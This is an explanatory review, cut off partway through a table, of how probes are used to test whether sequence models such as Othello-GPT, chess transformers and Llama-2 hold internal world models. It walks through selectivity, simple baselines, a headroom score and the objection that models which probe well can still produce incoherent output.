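# Probe evidence for world models in sequence models and the incoherence objection

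## Probes, world states and three claims about a model

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text, the next move of a game or the next turn of a taxi ride. Its training data contain only the sequences. Some researchers nonetheless argue that such networks develop a "world model", an internal representation of the board or city that the sequences are about. Much of their evidence comes from probes, which are small predictors that infer facts about the world from the numbers inside the network. The main objection to this evidence is that networks that do well under a probe can still produce output that fits no possible world.

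In the best-known case, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A probe recovered the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of examples, and almost every turn that the networks ranked first was legal. The paper then rebuilt a street map from the routes one of the models generated. The map had streets that cannot exist, including some labelled north-west that ran east and some that would need flyovers above other streets. Both results are about the same networks, so at least one must mean less than it first appears to. Finding out which requires care about what a probe measures and what people mean when they say that a model "has a world model".

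### How a probe works

A convenient example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The network replaces each move with a list of 512 numbers and passes these lists through eight layers. Each layer updates the list at every position in the sequence by adding information drawn only from that position and earlier ones. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the latest position into a score for each possible next move. A probe receives only the network's activations, which are the numbers in the list at a given layer and position.

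To build a probe for one square of the board, a researcher runs many partial games through the trained network with its weights frozen and saves the activations after the latest move. An ordinary program replays the same games and labels the square black, white or empty. The researcher trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations on 80% of these pairs and counts its errors on the other 20%. The world state here is the board position, which Othello-GPT never receives.

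The procedure for a continuous quantity differs only in the predictor and the score. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of tens of thousands of places through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and saved the activations at the last token (word or word fragment) of each name. They then looked for the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

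where each row of A holds the activations for one place, Y holds the true latitudes and longitudes, and the λ term penalises large weights so that the probe does not fit noise. Their main score was R², the share of a quantity's variance that a predictor explains:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the target)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. A probe with a high R² can still make sizeable errors. If latitudes in a test set have a variance of 400 squared degrees and a probe's mean squared error is 40, then R² is 0.9 and the typical error is about six degrees, or 700 kilometres.

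A probe's score also needs a baseline for comparison. Li and colleagues ran the same probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights, which is a harder baseline to beat than blind guessing because even a random network preserves some information about the moves. John Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* explains that a successful result supports only the claim that a stated family of predictors, trained in a stated way on stated data, can predict the property on held-out examples better than a baseline can. A property that meets this standard is decodable.

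### When the probe does the work

The choice of predictor matters because nonlinear probes can find information that linear ones miss. A linear probe makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the activations, so it cannot combine them in more complicated ways. Suppose a property holds exactly when one of two activations is positive and the other is not. No weighted sum separates these cases from the rest, but a probe with a hidden layer, which is a small neural network, easily can.

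Probes can also compute things that the model never computed. If the activations preserve the whole input, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task it could learn from the input itself. Hewitt compares this to a camera, which nobody credits with image classification just because a network can classify its photographs. In Othello, a powerful probe could work out the board by itself from activations that were just a compressed list of moves. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in her essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, gives this as her reason for being unimpressed by the nonlinear probes of the first Othello study. She changed her mind when later work succeeded with linear probes.

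Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. Suppose a language has three words, "dog", "cat" and "ran", and a probe has to label each word as a noun or a verb. A control task replaces the real labels with random ones. A coin toss for each word decides its label in every sentence, so "dog" might become a verb and "ran" a noun. The language model can't have learned these labels, because they were chosen at random after the model was trained. A probe that gets them right on new sentences must have identified each word and looked up a label it had memorised, and it could have done the same with the real labels.

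"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" defines selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The paper reports results for 45 part-of-speech tags on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points on the real task but gave the probe far more capacity to memorise. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real task and raised selectivity to 16.6, so nonlinear probes can be made more selective. Dropout, the usual method of restraining them, did not reliably help.

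Selectivity has also drawn criticism. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves a control task optimally, which makes the task a poor likeness of real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when the probes ran on a random model. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, contrary to the original assumption. Selectivity seems most useful for choosing between probes on the same activations, which is close to how Hewitt and Liang presented it.

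Linear probes are less likely to learn information that the model lacks, but they still can. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a model that stores only which country a place is in, with a separate direction in its activations for each country. A linear probe could give each direction a weight equal to that country's latitude and place every city at the centre of its country. The probe would have learned the geography from its training labels, not from the model.

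### When the input gives the answer away

Even if the probe is simple and selective, the input may already reveal the answer. A place name that begins with "San" is more likely to be in the Americas than in Scandinavia, and a predictor can pick that up from the spelling. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) therefore count a world model as learned only if no function of the same simple type as the probe can extract it from the input. They warn that this condition is harder to meet than it looks, because tables of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography and of social facts.

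That condition gives a yes or a no. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint from October, turns it into a scale. The floor is the best score that a declared set of simple inputs can reach, such as the letter fragments of a place name. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's result becomes the share of the headroom that it recovers:

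U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a probe has an R² of 0.60, with a floor of 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.90, then U = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, and most of the apparent success was available without the model. If the floor is 0.10 and the ceiling 0.70, the same probe score gives U = 0.50 / 0.60, or about 0.83. With a floor of 0.65, U is negative. Negative values occur in practice. Garg finds that one well-known linear probe of Othello-GPT scores below a floor calculated without accounting for disc flips.

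The scale can also reverse the interpretation of a change. Garg trained small transformers to estimate an effect from several simulated studies and probed them for the studies' combined precision. When the data became noisier, the inputs contained less information about the target, and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which on its own would suggest damage to the representation, but U barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.82.

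U is only as reliable as its two reference points, the floor and the ceiling. It also depends on which inputs are counted as simple, and changing that choice changes what U measures. Underestimating the floor or the ceiling makes U too high. For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board, but for place names nobody knows the true ceiling. Garg sets it to 1 there, which can only lower U. Even a U of 1 would not show whether the model uses the information.

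### Decodable, used, coherent

"The model has a world model" can mean that the world state is decodable from the model's activations, that the model uses this state to choose its output, or that the model is coherent. A coherent model treats states and the transitions between them consistently, so it always allows the same continuations from the same state, whichever sequence led there.

An invented example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. A counter starts on square 3 of a track with squares 1 to 5. Each sequence is a list of steps, L or R, and a step off either end is illegal. The world state is the counter's current square.

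One model's activations happen to contain the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, so a linear probe reads the square perfectly. But the model chooses its next step by reversing the last one, which is always legal because the counter can return to the square it just left. Overwriting the stored count doesn't change the output, because the model doesn't use the square that the probe decodes.

Another model stores the square and does use it. When the stored number is changed from 5 to 2, the model correctly adds R to its moves. But it fails to count one R whenever the history contains R L R L. After R R, the counter is on square 5 and the model correctly gives L as the only move. After R L R L R R, the counter is also on square 5, but the stored number is 4, so the model includes R, which would take the counter off the track. If such histories make up 2% of a test set, the probe still scores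 98% and the edits still work. The model uses a decodable state but is incoherent. Coherence must hold for every history, so a rare fault can break it while barely changing probe scores and edit results, which are averages over a sample.

The three properties also cannot be ordered so that each one implies those before it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mention a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a table of move sequences. They think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game, even though its behaviour is flawless.

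Researchers use "world model" for different parts of this list, which explains much of the disagreement. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition and proposes defining it as the non-trivial recovery of the hidden variables that generated the data. In the Othello study, Li and colleagues meant an understandable model of the process that produces the sequences. They looked for it with probes, then edited the activations to see whether the predicted moves changed, so their claim covers both decodability and use. Gurnee and Tegmark claim less. They describe their coordinates and dates as "basic ingredients" of a world model, say explicitly that these do not amount to a dynamic causal one, and note that decoding a feature does not show that the model uses it. On some philosophical accounts, decoding does not even show that the model represents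 the feature, because an internal state is a representation only if it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour and helps to explain its success. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw on such accounts in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

Vafa and colleagues define a world model by the sequences a model can generate, not by its activations. They treat the world as a finite automaton, a finite set of states with fixed rules for which moves each state allows and where they lead. A model recovers that world if the sequences it can generate after any valid history are exactly the valid ones, which is a demanding definition of coherence. Mitchell instead requires a world model to capture what is causal in the world, in an abstract or compressed form that an agent can use without much work. A network that tracked the Othello board through thousands of narrow rules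 could pass every probing and editing test and still not meet her definition. She accepts that Othello-GPT's board encoding is causal but doubts that it is abstract.

Under these definitions, the two Manhattan results are consistent. The probe shows that the taxi's intersection is decodable, and the impossible streets show that the routes are not coherent. Neither result identifies the source of the incoherence. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot identify it, since the same illegal turns can result from a bad map or from poor use of a good one.

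## Reading the board from Othello and chess models

Board games are the easiest place to test a probe because the labels are exact and the highest possible accuracy is known. Researchers can also calculate how much of the position can be guessed from simple facts about the moves. Most of this work uses Othello, where move lists leave out much of what happens on the board.

### Why a list of Othello moves is not a board

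Othello has two players, Black and White, who take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. Every trapped disc then changes colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

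In Othello, one move can flip many discs in several directions. With rows labelled A to H and columns 1 to 8, Black starts on D4 and E5, and White starts on D5 and E4. Black opens with C5, which traps D5 and turns it black. White replies with C4, which turns D4 white. Black then plays C3, which traps C4 along the row and D4 along a diagonal, so both turn black. The move list is now C5, C4, C3. White placed the disc on C4, but it is now black. D4 has changed colour twice, although it doesn't appear in the list.

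A weighted sum of the moves in such a list is enough to tell which squares are occupied, since a disc never leaves the board. The colour of a disc is much harder to work out, because it depends on every later move that flipped the disc, and whether a move flipped it depends on the colours of other discs at that moment. Any predictor that gets the colours right has to take account of the flips somehow.

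### What the first Othello study found

Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on 80% of a collection of about 140,000 championship games between human players. They then gave each network partial games from outside its training data and checked whether the move it ranked first was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained copy.

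A network could achieve this by memorising games. To test for that, Li and colleagues trained a new network on 20 million synthetic games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate was still only 0.02%, on sequences that it could not have memorised. It may, however, have met some of the test positions in training, because different openings can lead to the same position. But the network receives only moves, so to benefit from this it would have to treat two different lists of moves as leading to the same position, which already requires something like a board.

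Li and colleagues then looked for that board with probes that labelled each square black, white or empty. The results below are converted from their reported error rates for the network trained on synthetic games and for an untrained copy.

| Layer | Linear probe, untrained (%) | Linear probe, trained (%) | Nonlinear probe, untrained (%) | Nonlinear probe, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 74.5 | 88.7 |
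| 2 | 72.9 | 79.5 | 74.6 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 74.5 | 95.2 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 96.6 |
| 5 | 71.7 | 78.9 | 74.0 | 97.6 |
| 6 | 71.5 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 98.2 |
| 7 | 71.3 | 77.8 | 73.8 | 98.3 |
| 8 | 71.1 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 95.4 |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes, which had one hidden layer, reached 98.3% accuracy. On the championship network, which plays more illegal moves, the nonlinear probes peaked at 90.6%.

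The nonlinear probes may have computed the board themselves. Results from the untrained network are evidence against this, though not conclusive. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by less than three points on the untrained network, compared with 10 to 20 points on the trained one. If the probes could calculate flips from a compressed record of the moves, they should have been able to do so to some extent on the untrained network too. However, that network may scramble the order of the moves, which could make its activations harder to use for reasons unrelated to any board.

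Accuracy kept rising as Li and colleagues added hidden units to the probe, so the score depends partly on the probe's size. Probes of moderate size did best on squares that had last changed neither very recently nor very long ago, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the network updates its board with some delay and later loses parts of it. They also concluded that Othello-GPT's representation of the board is nonlinear "in an essential way". This turned out to be wrong, or at least to depend on how one labels the discs.

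### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same synthetic network with different labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached between 90.9% and 99.6% accuracy, depending on the layer, while those for black, white and empty never exceeded 75.0%.

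The new labels contain no extra information, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set into the other. They matter because a linear probe cannot do the translation. Let c be the colour of a square, with +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty. Let p be the player to move, with +1 for Black and −1 for White. The relative code is then

r = c · p

which is +1 for my disc, −1 for yours and 0 for an empty square. Suppose that the activations contain r and p, and that a linear probe calculates

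s = w·r + v·p + b

and answers "black" if s is positive and "white" if it is negative. A black disc has either r = 1 and p = 1, or r = −1 and p = −1. The probe gets both cases right only if w + v + b > 0 and −w − v + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. A white disc has either r = 1 and p = −1, or r = −1 and p = 1. Those cases require w − v + b < 0 and −w + v + b < 0, which together give b < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. When it is Black's turn, the probe needs a positive weight on r, and when it is White's turn, it needs a negative one.

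A hidden layer removes the problem. The colour is

c = (|r + p| − |r − p|) / 2

for every combination of r and p, including empty squares, and four hidden units are enough to calculate the two absolute values. The nonlinear probes of the first study could therefore have succeeded by reading a relative board and multiplying it by the player to move. On this account they did do some of the work, but it was a trivial conversion and not the hard part of calculating the flips.

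In hindsight, the relative code is the natural one for this task. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules, so a network that stores "mine" and "yours" can use one rule for legal moves. Storing "black" and "white" would require either two rules or an extra step. The player to move is also usually clear from whether the number of moves so far is odd or even, but not after a pass, which the move list does not record. Garg tested the same network on 1,000 new random games, and its first choice was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in 98.67% of positions after a pass.

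In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) obtained almost the same result with an eight-layer network they trained themselves. With the old labels, their linear probes were between 74.9% and 75.8% accurate at every layer. With the relative labels, accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 98.3% after the fourth and 99.5% after the sixth. Since separately trained networks gave similar results, the relative code is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

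These accuracies are per square, so they make a probe look slightly better than it is at recovering the whole position. At 99.6%, a probe gets about one square wrong in every four boards. At 98.3% it gets about one wrong per board, and at 75% it gets 16 wrong per board. Nanda and colleagues also found that accuracy drops towards the end of the game.

They also found that a linear probe can identify which discs the latest move flipped. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flipped discs it finds with the share of discs it labels as flipped that really were, reached 97.1 out of 100. F1 suits this task better than accuracy because most discs do not flip on a given move, so a probe that labeled every disc "not flipped" would have high accuracy without finding any flipped discs.

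A negative probe result can depend on how the researcher describes the board. The failure of linear probes for black and white showed only that this description was not linear, though Li and colleagues reasonably concluded that the board itself was not. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Positive results carry the same danger, since a probe that succeeds with the researcher's labels may still be translating from different labels that the network uses.

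### Smaller networks, chess and other architectures

Probes can decode a fairly good board after very little computation. Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello models with between one and eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier positions), chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could also read a relative board from the one-layer models. Probe accuracy after the first layer was similar in models with one, four and eight layers, at about 91%. However, editing the board in the one-layer models did not steer their moves.

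Othello-GPT's best results come from random games, which are more uniform than most real sequences. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tried the method on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. He trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". This notation gives the type of piece and the square it moves to, but usually not the square it came from. The networks learned to play legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. Each of 100 sampled games had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn, so the networks were not simply replaying games they had seen.

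A chess square can be empty or hold one of six types of piece in either colour, which gives 13 possible states. Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square on 10,000 games and tested it on another 10,000. He used separate probes for White's turns and Black's turns, which avoids the problem of the relative code. Within each group, p is constant, so r is either the same as c or its opposite, and a linear probe can read either. The best probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger one.

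Probes of untrained networks scored about 75%, partly because a chessboard never has more than 32 pieces on its 64 squares, so guessing "empty" for every square is right at least half the time. The scores for individual pieces are more informative. The F1 for bishops was between 0.47 and 0.49 in the untrained networks and above 0.98 in the trained ones. For every type of piece, the trained networks scored at least 0.97 and the untrained ones no more than 0.69.

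Probe accuracy on the board state peaked at layer 6 of the 8-layer model, while the 16-layer model did not reach a comparable level until layer 12. Karvonen had expected a network to compute the board state as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

Karvonen's probes also detected players' skill, which is not part of the board state. He trained linear probes to distinguish players with Elo ratings below 1550 from those rated above 2050, using the activations between turns 25 and 35. An Elo rating estimates a player's strength from past results. The probes were right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained one. The game records contained no ratings, but weaker players make different moves, so an estimate of strength helps to predict the next move.

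The chess result suggests that the championship Othello network did worse because it had too few games, as Karvonen had suspected. His chess collection was about 120 times the size of the larger source of human Othello games. Chess and Othello differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of data. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) provide better evidence in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven kinds of language model on varying numbers of Othello games. With all the synthetic games, every model's error rate was below 0.1%. With 200,000 synthetic games, more than the entire championship collection, the error rates were between 14% and 45%. Synthetic games are therefore not easier to learn from, and the first study had far more of them.

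Yuan and Søgaard tested seven models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5), which cover two common transformer designs. Prior training on ordinary text did not consistently help and often raised the error rate. They also asked the models for two moves in a row, and error rates with all the synthetic data rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. They see this as a sign that longer planning is hard. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because adding a legal move to a legal random game produces another legal game, which the models should handle about as well as the first.

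Their main contribution is a way to compare models without probes. They ran the same partial games through two models and collected the activations from each model's final layer. They then looked for a linear map W that makes the first model's activations F₁ resemble the second model's activations F₂, by minimising

‖W·F₁ − F₂‖

The supervised version uses matching pairs of activations for the same positions. The unsupervised version has no such pairs. Instead, a second network is trained to distinguish the mapped activations from the real ones, and the map is adjusted until they are difficult to tell apart. The map is then refined using the mapped and real activations that match best. The results are reported as cosine similarity, which is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction. The unsupervised version produced similarities from 72.6% to 97.2%.

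Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It shows that models of different designs arrive at related representations, and it avoids the risk that a probe learns the board from its labels. But the method compares models only with each other, not with the board, so two networks that stored only the move number and the list of occupied squares could also align well. The abstract's claim of up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding" is hard to reconcile with the alignment results, where the highest figure is 97.2% and measures similarity, not accuracy.

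The models in this comparison were also poor players. They had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on synthetic games chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. Any representation they shared did not let them follow the rules reliably.

Yuan and Søgaard also compared the vectors for individual squares. In their examples, the square with the vector closest to that of the model's preferred move was next to that move on the board. This is a sign of spatial structure, but such structure can appear without training. When Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes, even an untrained network produced a jumbled version of the board's grid.

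### How much simple baselines explain

An accuracy of 75% on Othello is less impressive when compared with what a predictor could score without tracking the board. The simplest such predictor answers "empty" for every square. After t moves, 60 − t of the 64 squares are empty, which averages about 30 over a full game, so this predictor is right about 47% of the time. A slightly better one uses the most likely state of each square at each point in the game. Squares near the centre fill up early, and the four central squares are never empty. Nanda and colleagues calculated these likelihoods from 60,000 training games and got an accuracy of 61.8%.

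Knowing which squares are occupied helps more. A predictor that identified every occupied square but guessed each disc's colour at random would score 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 73.5%, close to the 75% that Nanda and Hazineh's teams found with linear black/white probes. Occupied squares are also easy to identify from the network. Nanda and colleagues separated them from empty ones with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer.

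This probably explains why the untrained networks in the first study scored between 71% and 75%, since a probe can recover the occupied squares from whatever information about the moves remains after passing through random weights. Nanda and colleagues report a much lower figure for their untrained network, between 34% and 37%. Answering "empty" every time would score higher, so a linear probe could probably do better. The figures from Li and colleagues are the safer baseline, and the improvement from training is smaller when measured against them.

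Garg built a more demanding baseline from facts about the moves, without the flips. He took eight random positions from each of his 1,000 games and trained several kinds of predictor on increasingly detailed descriptions of each square. The most detailed description recorded whether the square had been played on, by which player and how many moves ago. This describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. In the example above, it would wrongly show C4 and D5 as white. It would get D4 right, but only because that disc flipped twice.

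Garg then fitted his own probes to Othello-GPT and tested them on the same positions. The accuracies were as follows.

| Predictor | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| The same, with details of recent moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| The same, with who placed each disc and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe of Othello-GPT | 0.745 | 0.986 |
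| Nonlinear probe of Othello-GPT | 0.892 | 0.985 |

The fourth row is the baseline a probe must beat to show that the network has accounted for flips. This baseline gets most of its accuracy from empty squares, and on occupied squares alone it is right only 64% of the time with the black/white labels.

The black/white floor is about 0.804 before rounding, which leaves a headroom of 0.196. The linear black/white probe scores 0.745, below the floor, so its U, the share of the headroom it recovers, is (0.745 − 0.804) / 0.196, or −0.30. A linear predictor given the same description as the floor's predictors scores 0.76, also higher than the probe, so the floor's use of more powerful predictors is not the only reason the probe falls short. The nonlinear probe has U = (0.892 − 0.804) / 0.196, or 0.45. With the relative labels, the linear probe recovers 0.92 of the headroom.

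The 0.45 understates how many of the flips the network has captured. Either set of labels can be converted into the other once the player to move is known, so activations from which a probe recovers the relative board with 98.6% accuracy must contain nearly all of the black/white board as well. The nonlinear probe had too little training data to learn the conversion. Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original study used, and he describes his probe scores as lower bounds for this reason. Against the same floor, the 98.3% that Li and colleagues obtained gives a U of about 0.91. This is almost the same as the figure for the relative code, though the comparison is rough because the test positions differ.

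The one-layer networks do less well on this scale. Their accuracy of about 91%, against a floor of 81%, gives a U of roughly 0.5, so a single layer seems to recover about half of what the flips add. Some of that could come from rules of thumb, such as treating a disc as more likely to have flipped if the opponent has just played nearby. Garg notes that including approximate flip rules in the floor would raise it and lower every U. This explanation is less plausible for the deeper networks, because rules that are right on more than 99% of squares are close to exact.

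The chess results have no comparable floor. Karvonen compared his probes with untrained networks, but chess notation reveals more of the board than an Othello move does. It names the piece and its destination, and most moves change only two squares. A predictor that stored the last piece to arrive on each square, and otherwise assumed the starting position, might do well without tracking the game properly. It would have to do very well to undermine the result, though, because even with a floor of 0.95, the larger network's 99.6% would give a U of 0.92.

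## Reading coordinates and dates from language models

In Othello or chess, a network can in principle compute the board from the moves, but a language model can't compute a city's location from its name. It can only have learned the location from text during training, and it is unclear in what form. The model might store something like a map, or it might store associations between place names and the words that tend to occur near them, from which the probe constructs the map.

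Gurnee and Tegmark contrast "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" with more coherent representations that reflect the real world, and they report evidence for the latter in Llama-2. That conclusion depends on how well a probe can predict coordinates and dates from the same names without a language model, which they did not test.

### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets of names, three with locations and three with dates. The world dataset contains cities, lakes, buildings and other places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in three years. The other two location datasets cover the United States and New York City. The dates are the death years of historical figures since 1000 BC, the release dates of songs, films and books since 1950, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

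Gurnee and Tegmark probed three sizes of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), at the last token of each name. About a quarter of the world places ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the last token would not be the name of a state. The table gives R², the share of variance explained, on names not used to train the probes, for a layer 60% of the way through each network.

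| Dataset | Names | Linear, 7B | Linear, 13B | Linear, 70B | Nonlinear, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
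| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Scores rose with model size in every dataset. Within each model, they rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Pythia, an older family of open models, did clearly worse than Llama-2, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because it was trained on 300 billion tokens rather than two trillion. Nonlinear probes never beat linear ones by more than 0.02 and sometimes scored lower. There is no sign here of the problem with black and white discs in Othello, where a linear probe missed information that a nonlinear one could find.

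Asking for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name barely changed the probes' scores. Gurnee and Tegmark reason that a model should retrieve the location even without a question, because it has to prepare for whatever text might follow the name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected, and writing the names in capitals lowered them somewhat. For headlines, probing at a full stop added to the end worked better than probing at the last word.

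### Held-out countries and single neurons

To check that their probes had not simply learned each country's position from the labels, Gurnee and Tegmark trained new probes with one country left out at a time and tested each on the country left out.

They measured the results with a proximity error. For Lisbon, for example, this is the share of all places whose predicted location is closer to the real Lisbon than Lisbon's own predicted location is. Random predictions score 0.5. For the 70B model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had seen no places in the same country. Leaving out a US state raised it from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from random. The error for dates rose much less, by at most 0.018 when a whole century, decade or year was left out.

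The probes tended to place a country left out of their training data correctly relative to other countries but wrongly in absolute terms. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that Llama-2 has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They concede that a hierarchy of regional features could give the same result. A probe trained on Spain and France could place Portugal roughly right by using features common to western Europe, even if the model had no coordinates.

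A similar worry is that the model might store the latitudes of cities and lakes in unrelated ways, with the probe adding them up. Probes trained without a given type of place did slightly worse on it than ordinary probes, with an error of 0.147 against 0.113. The main exception was songs, films and books, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271.

Gurnee and Tegmark also searched for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. Some of these neurons track location or date fairly well on their own, for every type of name in the dataset. Nobody trained the neurons on coordinates, so their behaviour cannot come from the labels. However, the search relied on probes trained with those labels, and a neuron that is active for the vocabulary of one hemisphere would also correlate with latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark call the neurons "very strong evidence" that the model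 has learned and uses spatial and temporal features. The correlations are better evidence that the model has learned these features than that it uses them, which Gurnee and Tegmark tested separately by changing the neurons' values.

### Maps from word counts

Researchers had found geography in word statistics long before Llama-2. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) estimated the positions of 50 large US cities from three American newspapers. They counted which words appeared in which paragraphs, compressed the counts to 300 numbers per word and calculated how similar each pair of city names was. A standard algorithm then arranged the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. The procedure used no coordinates, but the arrangement resembled the real map. The correlation between the two, with both dimensions taken together, was 0.53 for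 the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

A map made this way does not show which direction is north. Gatti and colleagues (2022) note in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* that the newspaper data could not distinguish the real map from one with north and south reversed. A probe gets its axes from its training labels, and Gurnee and Tegmark think their probe also learned the absolute positions of countries from its labels.

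The closest precedent for the Llama-2 study is *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021). It trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and from Word2Vec. Word2Vec is a set of static word vectors. Each word has one list of numbers, learned from the words that occur near it, and the list is the same in every sentence.

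Liétard and colleagues measured how much each probe reduced the average error in kilometres compared with a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With nonlinear probes, Word2Vec had the largest reduction, 67%, compared with 59% for the large version of BERT and 42% for GPT-2. With linear probes, only the large BERT beat Word2Vec. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, accurate enough to identify the continent but little more. The researchers called the models' geographic knowledge limited.

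Gurnee and Tegmark discount this result because the models were small. The largest had 345 million parameters, about a two-hundredth of the largest Llama-2. (Their other complaint about earlier work, that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities, does not apply to Liétard and colleagues.) Size probably mattered, since the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa beat the smaller ones, but it does not explain why Word2Vec, which has no layers, did about as well as any of them. The amount of training text may be part of the reason, because the Word2Vec vectors were trained on at least 100 billion words of news and BERT on about 3.3 billion.

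Soon after the Llama-2 study appeared, the researcher Sebastian Ruder argued in a newsletter post, *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, that its map was unsurprising given what word vectors could already do. He asked for a comparison with earlier models. Two preprints from 2026 make different versions of this comparison, using the data Gurnee and Tegmark released.

### How much the spelling gives away

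Garg first counted the fragments of two to four characters in each name and trained several kinds of predictor on the counts, using the same split into training and test names. The best predictor's R² is the floor. The last two columns give U, the share of the gap between this floor and a ceiling of 1 that the published linear probes recover.

| Dataset | Spelling floor | U, Llama-2-7B | U, Llama-2-70B |
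|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
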